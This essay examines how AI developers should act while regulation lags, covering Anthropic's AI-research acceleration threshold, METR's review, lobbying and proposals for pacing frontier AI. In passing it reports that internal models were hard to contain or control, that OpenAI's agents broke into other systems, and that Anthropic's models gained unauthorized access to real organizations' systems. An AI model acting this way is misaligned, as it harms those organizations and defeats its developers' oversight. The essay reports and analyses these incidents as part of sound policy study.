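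The study of company documents omits OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was listed on a stock exchange. Anthropic has since warned investors of existential risks, which is far more than most companies in the sample had acknowledged. But the warning appeared in a prospectus, where the law requires companies to disclose important risks, so it supports the case for compulsory disclosure at least as much as it shows voluntary candor.

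### Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic treats the automation of AI research as a danger because it could bring on the other dangers very quickly. Under its policy, the threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

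Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of the models grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July version makes clear that a steady pace of progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if other causes had halved the rate of progress and AI had restored it, the threshold would not be met. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect a runaway acceleration. That aim is sensible, but the company was redefining the threshold while approaching it.

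Anthropic gave internal data to METR, an organization that tests AI models, and METR published its assessment on November 5. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The public could not fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said publishing that evidence could help other developers speed up too.

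On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

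This was a better outcome than Jensen would have expected. METR, an outside organization, examined Anthropic's account and publicly disagreed with it, and within a week Anthropic announced that it had crossed its own threshold. METR may not have caused the announcement, since Anthropic had already told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold and had a legal reason to keep its prospectus accurate. METR was also able to examine the account only because Anthropic gave it access.

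Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Its plan for this stage includes stronger security projects, logs of all critical development work, and closer testing of its models. The policy also requires an independent review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic would see almost everything and could publish their criticism, but they could not block a release. The policy's wording leaves it unclear whether the November declaration triggers this requirement, since Anthropic does not think its newest released model has crossed the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, settles such questions.

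Anthropic also has a strong commercial interest in using AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that this is the company's core business plan and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Its managers are therefore deciding how cautious to be about something they have told investors the company needs.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use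 only.

OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

Worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so the story can't show how common these doubts are. But some staff have expressed similar doubts under their own names. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests Anthropic's methods for controlling models, said in September that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent AI.

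Employees can hold managers to account in ways that the public cannot. They see the test results and can quit, and a developer that loses its best researchers will soon fall behind. Anthropic makes this easier by promising in its policy to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and by barring agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. But employees represent humanity poorly, because many own shares in the company and those who worry most may resign, leaving the decision to colleagues who worry less.

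Neither company made a definite commitment in its response to Axios. "May slow down" specifies no test result that would require a delay, so nobody could later show that the company had broken its word. Anthropic is right that internal use can be dangerous, as the break-in by OpenAI's agents showed. The decision to use a model inside the company may therefore matter as much as the decision to sell it, and outsiders are even less likely to hear about the decision to use it.

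### What companies' discretion has achieved

Companies can investigate problems that a regulator would not know about. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic then made them public. An inspector who lacked access to the records or the skill to interpret them could not have done this. In September the heads of both companies promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access.

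Published frameworks have been useful even when companies failed to follow them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and critics could object only because the company had put that promise in writing. GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Without these examples, a legislature acting in 2023 might have written worse rules.

Withholding a model can also cost a company far more than any fine. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If holding back a stronger model for three months reduced its sales by 5%, it would lose $840 million, while the maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million. So if the companies are withholding models for safety, fear of fines is very unlikely to be the reason. Their managers may care about the danger, or they may expect an accident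 to cost more than the lost sales.

A company that withholds a model from customers can still benefit from it, because its own researchers can use it to build the next one. The most powerful models may also be too expensive to offer widely. Outsiders cannot tell how much a company gives up by delaying a release without knowing what it would have done if the model had been safe.

### Why there is no comparison group yet

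A fair test of the public-regulation argument would compare developers that set their own limits with similar developers under a strict public limit. Nobody can make that comparison yet, because no government has set such a limit. Low scores for voluntary promises do not show that regulated companies would do better, since those companies might follow the letter of the law and hide more from inspectors.

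Wang and colleagues could not tell whether companies had changed their behavior because of the White House commitments or would have done the same things anyway. Comparing the companies with one another does not solve this problem. They found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, had the six highest scores. Membership might have made these companies more careful, but they are also large and prominent developers with more staff to write public reports.

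Climate policy offers better evidence. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies, according to a 2021 study that Saeri and colleagues cite. Researchers could measure the effect because the rule covered some companies and not others. AI law offers fewer such comparisons. The leading developers sell the same models in Europe and America, so a European rule may change their behavior in both places and leave no unaffected group.

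Even with a comparison group, researchers would have to compare break-ins, late reports, or safeguards that failed in tests, because a reckless developer might go years without causing a catastrophe. Voluntary disclosure distorts all of these measures. Anthropic's known safety record became worse when it searched its records, while a company that never searched would appear to have had no incidents.

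## What managers owe while regulation lags

It may be years before anyone knows whether strict public limits make AI developers safer, and managers have to act in the meantime. Heath and Norman's 2004 article bears on what they should do, because it links one company's duties to the rules a state should make for all companies and draws inferences in both directions.

If one company has a good reason to accept a duty, the same reason usually supports imposing that duty on every company. A chemical plant should not dump solvent into a river, because people downstream drink the water, and a competitor's solvent would harm them just as much. Conversely, a good reason against making a rule may mean that companies need not act as if the rule existed. An AI developer could then conclude that it may do whatever legislators have not forbidden.

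### When the lack of a rule amounts to permission

Suppose a legislature debates a ban on moving factories abroad. It hears from workers who would lose their jobs without the ban and customers who would pay more with it, then votes the ban down because it expects more harm than good. A manager who then moves a plant can fairly treat the question as settled. If she kept the plant open as if the ban had passed, she would be spending shareholders' money to overrule people with more authority than she has.

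The inference works here because the legislature's reason concerned the conduct itself. Legislatures leave conduct legal for many other reasons, and most of those do not support the inference.

| Why there is no rule | May a company treat the conduct as acceptable? |
|---|---|
| The legislature weighed the conduct and accepted it | Usually yes |
| A ban would cost too much to enforce | No, because a company can restrain itself cheaply |
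| Nobody knows how to write the rule | No, because the danger remains |
| The legislature has not considered the question | No, because nobody has judged it |
| The government has left the decision to companies | No, because they still have to make it |

Even real permission can become outdated. Legislators who voted in spring, based on what companies told them, have not judged a model that finished training in autumn. A developer with unpublished test results that might have changed the vote cannot treat that vote as permission.

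American policy is closest to the last row, although some officials talk as if it belonged in the first. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". That sounds as if he thinks the danger is too small to need a rule. But an adviser's opinion doesn't have the authority of a vote, and Sacks still told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and to stop asking for anything in return, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. His position leaves managers to decide how much danger is acceptable.

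### A developer whose rivals will not wait

Suppose a developer has finished a model that can do much of the work of building its successor. No law forbids using it this way, and doing so would be very profitable. The company's testers disagree about whether the company could control the result. An outside check would take 90 days, but two rivals are 60 days behind, and neither plans to wait.

Writers on business ethics and AI policy have defended at least five views of what a company should do when the law sets no rule. These views imply different actions for this developer.

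| Position | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Seek profit within existing law | Starts at once |
| Act as if an adequate rule were in force | Waits as long as a reasonable law would require |
| Take over the state's task | Consults the people affected and follows the outcome |
| Help to bring about just institutions | Presses for a law that would make all three companies wait |
| Refuse until a public body can judge | Does not start, however long that takes |

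Rival companies pose a problem for every position except the one that managers should pursue profit within the law. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarize the race objection: "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." They add that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

Whether one company's restraint makes the world safer depends on how the risks combine. If another company would cause the same harm anyway, restraint by the first doesn't prevent it. But if each company adds to the total harm, restraint by one reduces it, just as a filter on one factory makes the air cleaner even if a second factory never installs one.

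Suppose the developer's model has a 4 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if the developer starts work at once, and a 1 in 10,000 chance if it waits for the check. The two rivals together add 6 in 10,000 whatever the developer does. The total is about 10 in 10,000 if the developer starts at once and 7 in 10,000 if it waits. For a catastrophe that would kill 82 million people, waiting saves 24,600 lives on average, even though both rivals go ahead.

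The manager could answer that being first would let her company make its rivals safer. That influence would justify starting at once only if it cut the rivals' share of the danger from 6 in 10,000 to less than 3. The familiar remark that "they will do it anyway" suggests instead that she can't influence them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes how such influence might work. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" but admits that it works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

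The last admission is a serious problem for the argument. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic draws others into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for better safeguards, and that even the industry's best safeguards are inadequate. Amodei's evidence is also his own recollection of conversations with recruits. It makes some influence on rivals plausible, but it doesn't show whether that influence halves the danger from them or reduces it by a hundredth.

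The objection is also weaker when the delay is short. A developer with a 60-day lead would still be more than six weeks ahead after waiting 14 days, but a month behind after waiting 90. Competition therefore gives it a reason to hesitate over the last 30 days of the check, but hardly any reason to skip the first two weeks.

### Obeying the law, or the law there ought to be

The best argument for seeking profit within existing law is that managers are bad at guessing what the law should be. They will disagree with one another, and most of them will guess in their own favor. Existing law also includes product liability as well as AI statutes. Sacks argues that product liability should discipline AI developers instead of a system of official approvals, and Constantin points out that strict European liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026.

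Liability is a poor deterrent when a disaster would cause more damage than the company could pay for. Product liability is especially ill-suited to this case because the developer is using the model internally and has not sold anything. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants regulation "in addition to" liability and says that a company should not escape liability just by complying with a safety law. That combination is sensible, but it doesn't exist yet. Until it does, a manager who follows this position has to start the work whenever it is profitable.

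A manager handles the danger itself better by acting as if an adequate rule were in force. She asks what a reasonable legislature would require of every developer and does that, so she doesn't have to decide whether patients matter more than healthy people. Heath's principle that managers should not profit from market failures leads toward this approach.

But she has to imagine the rule, and she may imagine a lenient one. The rule might also be fair only if everyone obeyed it. A law that made all three companies wait 90 days would leave their order in the race unchanged, whereas a company that waits alone goes from first to last. Nobody thinks a driver must keep to the left just because the country ought to adopt that rule, since it has no point until other drivers follow it. A duty not to endanger strangers is different, because each company that obeys it removes some of the danger. The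 rule for AI is a mixture of the two, and most of its benefit may come either from one company's care or from everyone slowing down together.

Anthropic provides an unusually clear test because its chief executive, Amodei, has said what the rule should be. He proposes that the law require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself has adopted a 14-day wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on Reuters, also reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

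Fourteen days is between 16% and 23% of the wait Amodei wants for everyone. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates each measure's effect with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland generously assumes that the legal wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
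|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay does much less. In Lifland's model, it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are the middle of very wide ranges.

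Anthropic can defend waiting 14 days instead of 60 by pointing to its rivals, and a short wait does give it practice for a longer one. The defense would be stronger if the company explained why it can't wait longer than 14 days. On the morning of the announcement, its shares rose about 8%, to $98.85. One morning's trading proves little, but it doesn't suggest that investors found the wait expensive. They may have thought that two weeks would cost the company almost nothing, in which case it could probably have waited longer.

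### Companies as substitute governments

Some management scholars think the developer should do more than hold back. The theory of political corporate social responsibility, which Smith traces to Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo among others, treats companies as something like governments where the state is weak, taking on public tasks such as protecting basic rights. On this theory, their decisions gain legitimacy from open discussion among the people affected, in which the company listens to criticism and may have to change its plans.

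The best argument for the theory is practical. If a mining company is the only organization in a region with money, vehicles and doctors, people will die while it waits for a ministry to act. AI developers are in a similar position because they often learn what a model can do months before any official does.

Smith finds it unclear why a company in that position should take over the state's duties, and suggests three possible reasons. The company may benefit from the lack of oversight, impose burdens that require people's agreement, or be best placed to help. All three are true of the developer in the example, but they lead to different duties. A company that benefits from weak oversight should perhaps give up the benefit. One that imposes burdens on people should get their agreement or stop. Only being best placed to help gives a company a reason to govern, and it doesn't give the company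 a right to do so.

His other criticism draws on Habermas, whose work inspired the theory. Markets run on self-interest, so a company is poorly suited to hosting a discussion in which the better argument is supposed to win. In the 90 days available, the developer might assemble a panel of patients, translators and farmers from several countries. It would choose the members, write the briefing and decide which questions were open. If the panel voted to wait for a year, the developer would be under great pressure to proceed anyway. The rivals would not be bound by the result in any case.

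In Smith's alternative, states delegate some public choices to companies. A company's public responsibilities then cover only the goods it helps provide, so it avoids the unlimited duties that come with acting as a government. An AI developer would be responsible for the safety of AI, and perhaps for who gets access to it, but not for poverty or failing courts wherever it does business.

However, Smith's theory makes safety the manager's business without settling whether the developer should wait 14 days or 90. His advice for countries with weak institutions is more useful here. He suggests that companies concentrate on strengthening legitimate states instead of replacing them.

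### Helping to bring the rule about

Rawls provides a basis for that advice. He thought people have a natural duty to support just institutions and to help establish them where none exist, at least when they can do so without much sacrifice. Smith thinks the duty may apply to companies too. For an AI developer, it would mean asking for a public limit on catastrophic risk, giving legislators the information they need to write one, and not obstructing it.

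The race objection is weaker against this position than against the others. A law would also hold back rivals, so a manager can press for one without giving up her company's lead. Heath and Norman's inference also supports her, since a developer that thinks it should wait has a reason to want every developer to wait.

When Rawls made allowance for how burdensome a duty would be, he had in mind people who had not created the problem, so the allowance is not the loophole it looks like. A passer-by who sees a house on fire may have a duty only to phone for help, while the person who started the fire has a duty to do much more.

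A more serious objection is that a developer can call for a law and put its model to work the same day. A duty to seek regulation therefore has to come with some restraint, because otherwise a developer can use it to look responsible while taking the profit.

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down, which is a smaller request than a pause. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Within nine hours, the four biggest developers had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

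Amodei's November 30 essay is more detailed. He wants the law to require companies to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also require testing by government agencies or organizations they license, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Besides the waiting period, he would let the government block releases, training and internal use that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". He does not define "unacceptable", so an agency would have to, and it would face the problem that led New York to drop its ban on unreasonable risk. But a public body would at least decide how much danger people must accept, as the public-regulation argument requires.

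Other companies spoke up at about the same time. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before each new stage. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's proposal for a global pact on human control of AI, and Microsoft's head of AI said there was "no path forward without regulation". Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had passed no new law. That could change, although the White House may resist a bill. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined the calls for legislation.

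Lifland supports most of Amodei's list but thinks it falls well short. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because he expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years, much longer than the American lead. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. They disagree more about facts, such as how long safety work will take, than about duties. An American law might give researchers enough time if they need only another year, but no single country can give them ten.

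They agree that officials should hold the power to stop a model. Lifland admits that the officials would have to make disputed judgments with poor evidence, but still prefers this to "trusting the companies to accurately weigh the risks and benefits" of what they do.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He wrote that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the many small companies that adapt models for business customers cannot afford them.

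The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, but 40% of revenue for a start-up that brings in $50 million a year. Many such start-ups would close.

Legislators can prevent this by exempting small companies. If the duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, as most of California's and New York's do, the smallest company affected would pay 4%. An exemption has risks because small companies can also build dangerous models, and VandeHei and Allen note the particular worry about models that anyone can download and alter. But Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, which few start-ups can afford to train.

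His waiting period would also be an odd proposal from a company trying to protect its lead. It applies to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would restrain the leaders first and give followers time to catch up. The charge of protecting a lead is more plausible for mandatory audits, whose cost doesn't grow with the company.

Some people who want regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that no regulation is needed but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies can supply evidence without writing the law, so a manager who takes Rawls's duty seriously should be content to give legislators her test results and let her critics help draft the bill.

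The treatment of state laws is a good place to look for self-interest. Preemption is the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation and finds that it specifies preemption far more fully than how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who should assess models. Congress could pass such a plan and cancel the state rules at once, then take years to work out the replacements, which might lengthen the lag the law was meant to end. Amodei says a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas.

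### Money spent on the rules

Companies also spend money to influence the law. According to their federal disclosures, Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Meta's figure covers much besides AI, and the totals don't show which side of a bill a company was on.

Election spending is easier to interpret. In August 2025, a network of political committees called Leading the Future announced that it had more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, OpenAI's president. The network favored one national policy over differing state laws, and an early target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic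 gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards.

Anthropic has also backed particular bills. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei records the company's support for the California, New York and Illinois laws and calls for binding tests like those for aircraft. A company gives up little by supporting a law that mostly requires it to publish what it already publishes, but it would give up more by supporting official tests that could keep its own models off the market.

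This evidence shows that the companies and their investors were trying to influence when regulation would arrive and how strict it would be, so they cannot all describe the lag as something that merely happened to them. It does not show that money caused the delay in Congress. Members had other reasons to hesitate, and donors often give to politicians who already agree with them.

### Whether a company may plead a lag it helped to cause

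In contract law, a person who prevents a condition from being met can't use the unmet condition as an excuse. If a buyer agrees to pay for a house once an inspector approves it, and then locks the inspector out, he can't refuse to pay because no inspector has approved it. A developer that helped to defeat a safety rule is in much the same position when it says that no rule required it to wait.

The comparison does not fit a developer that published its objections to a vague ban and offered a clearer one, because that developer has not kept regulators out. A company should lose its plea if it opposed a rule because the rule would work, or if it hid evidence that legislators needed. Outsiders can seldom prove either, but the manager usually knows whether the company did so.

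Brockman helped fund a campaign against separate state laws and later signed a call for shared limits on AI. These actions are hard to judge together, because a person can consistently want one strict national rule and oppose fifty different state ones, and he may also have changed his mind. But if a campaign removes state rules before a national one exists, the companies it helped should not cite the resulting gap in regulation as permission.

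Developers can widen the lag by lobbying, but also by advancing the technology faster than lawmakers can follow. Every leading developer has moved this fast, including those that asked for regulation. Speed has also brought useful products, so it would be too harsh to conclude that each has wronged the public. But a company that sets the pace can, without anyone's permission, shorten the lag by slowing down. It therefore has a weaker excuse for the lag than a small competitor that is only trying to keep up.

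Losing the plea does not settle what the developer should do with its model. Its rivals are still 60 days behind, and if starting first would make everyone safer, the company's past lobbying doesn't change that. But because the company helped keep the public from deciding, its managers should need much better evidence than they otherwise would that going ahead reduces the danger.

### Slowing down together without a law

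The calls of September and November also weaken the assumption that rivals will not wait. If every leading developer would slow down provided the others did, each may be racing only because it doubts that the others would. In that case, companies need assurance that their rivals will slow down too, more than they need punishment.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Each company would separately adopt "common limits" on its models and promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Because each company would make its own promise, competitors would not have to negotiate a treaty.

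Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published the company's loss figures in reply. He also warned that loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could respect a limit on loss and still build a much more capable system.

The developer in the example could use such a scheme today. It could announce that it will wait two weeks in any case, and the full 90 days if both rivals promise the same within that time. It would lose little of its lead by making this offer. If the rivals refused, they could no longer say that they raced only because everyone else did.

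Promises of this kind need checking. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to inspections of each other's missile sites, though those two governments trusted each other less than AI companies do. The companies' investors may be harder to satisfy. The same article cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with bills that large has good reason to fear a long delay, though it chose to sign the agreements.

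### Refusing until a public body can judge

Under the strictest of the five positions, the developer leaves its model idle until a public body can examine it. The argument for this is strong where the harm is irreversible. Nobody has authorized the company to risk other people's lives, and it can reverse a mistaken decision to wait more reliably than a mistaken decision to start.

Waiting indefinitely also harms people. If the model would have sped up cancer research, patients die while the company waits for an agency that Congress may never create. Rivals will meanwhile have passed the company, and if the agency is ever created, it may have only their models to examine. Waiting makes the most sense when the danger is near 1 in 10, a level no legislature could reasonably accept, and much less sense at 1 in 10,000, which a legislature might well accept.

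The developer can avoid waiting forever by giving the decision to somebody else now. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe three stages. First, a company publishes who inside it can stop a model and how long its checks take, which it can do alone and without slowing down. Next, it signs a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop it. Finally, legislation makes the arrangement permanent.

Under such a contract, the manager in the example would no longer be judging her own case, and the 90-day check could end in a refusal she couldn't overrule. The outsider would still not be a public body, since the company would have picked it and voters couldn't remove it. But it could use whatever standard a government had published, and the contract could transfer its power to a regulator as soon as one existed.

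### Public ownership

If private managers cannot be trusted with the decision, a government could replace them by buying the company. Heath and Norman note calls for public ownership in industries whose externalities could be catastrophic. Public ownership of a frontier AI company would remove the shareholders who profit from speed. If the state bought every leading developer, it would also end the domestic race, since a single ministry could order all three companies in the example to wait.

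The history of nuclear power gives reason to doubt that state ownership would make AI developers safer. The Soviet state owned the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, so its managers had no shareholders to please. Officials had known about a dangerous flaw in its control rods and had not properly warned the operators. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974 because critics thought the commission was too lenient. A ministry that owned an AI developer would have the same conflict between promotion and safety, and the conflict would be stronger if the army wanted the models.

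Public ownership would not stop the race between countries, and might intensify it. Two governments that each own an AI developer may find it easier to sign an agreement, but they also have more reason to treat a rival's progress as a military threat. A farmer in Malawi would also still have no vote if an American agency replaced an American company.

A state can also control a few decisions without running the business. When Britain privatized companies such as Rolls-Royce, it kept a "golden share" that let it block certain changes, including foreign control. A similar share in an AI developer could let the state veto dangerous training runs and releases. The state would also need inspectors who understood the models, because a veto is of little use if it learns about a training run after the run has finished. A licensing law would give the state the same veto over every developer on its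 territory, including those founded later, without having to buy any of them.
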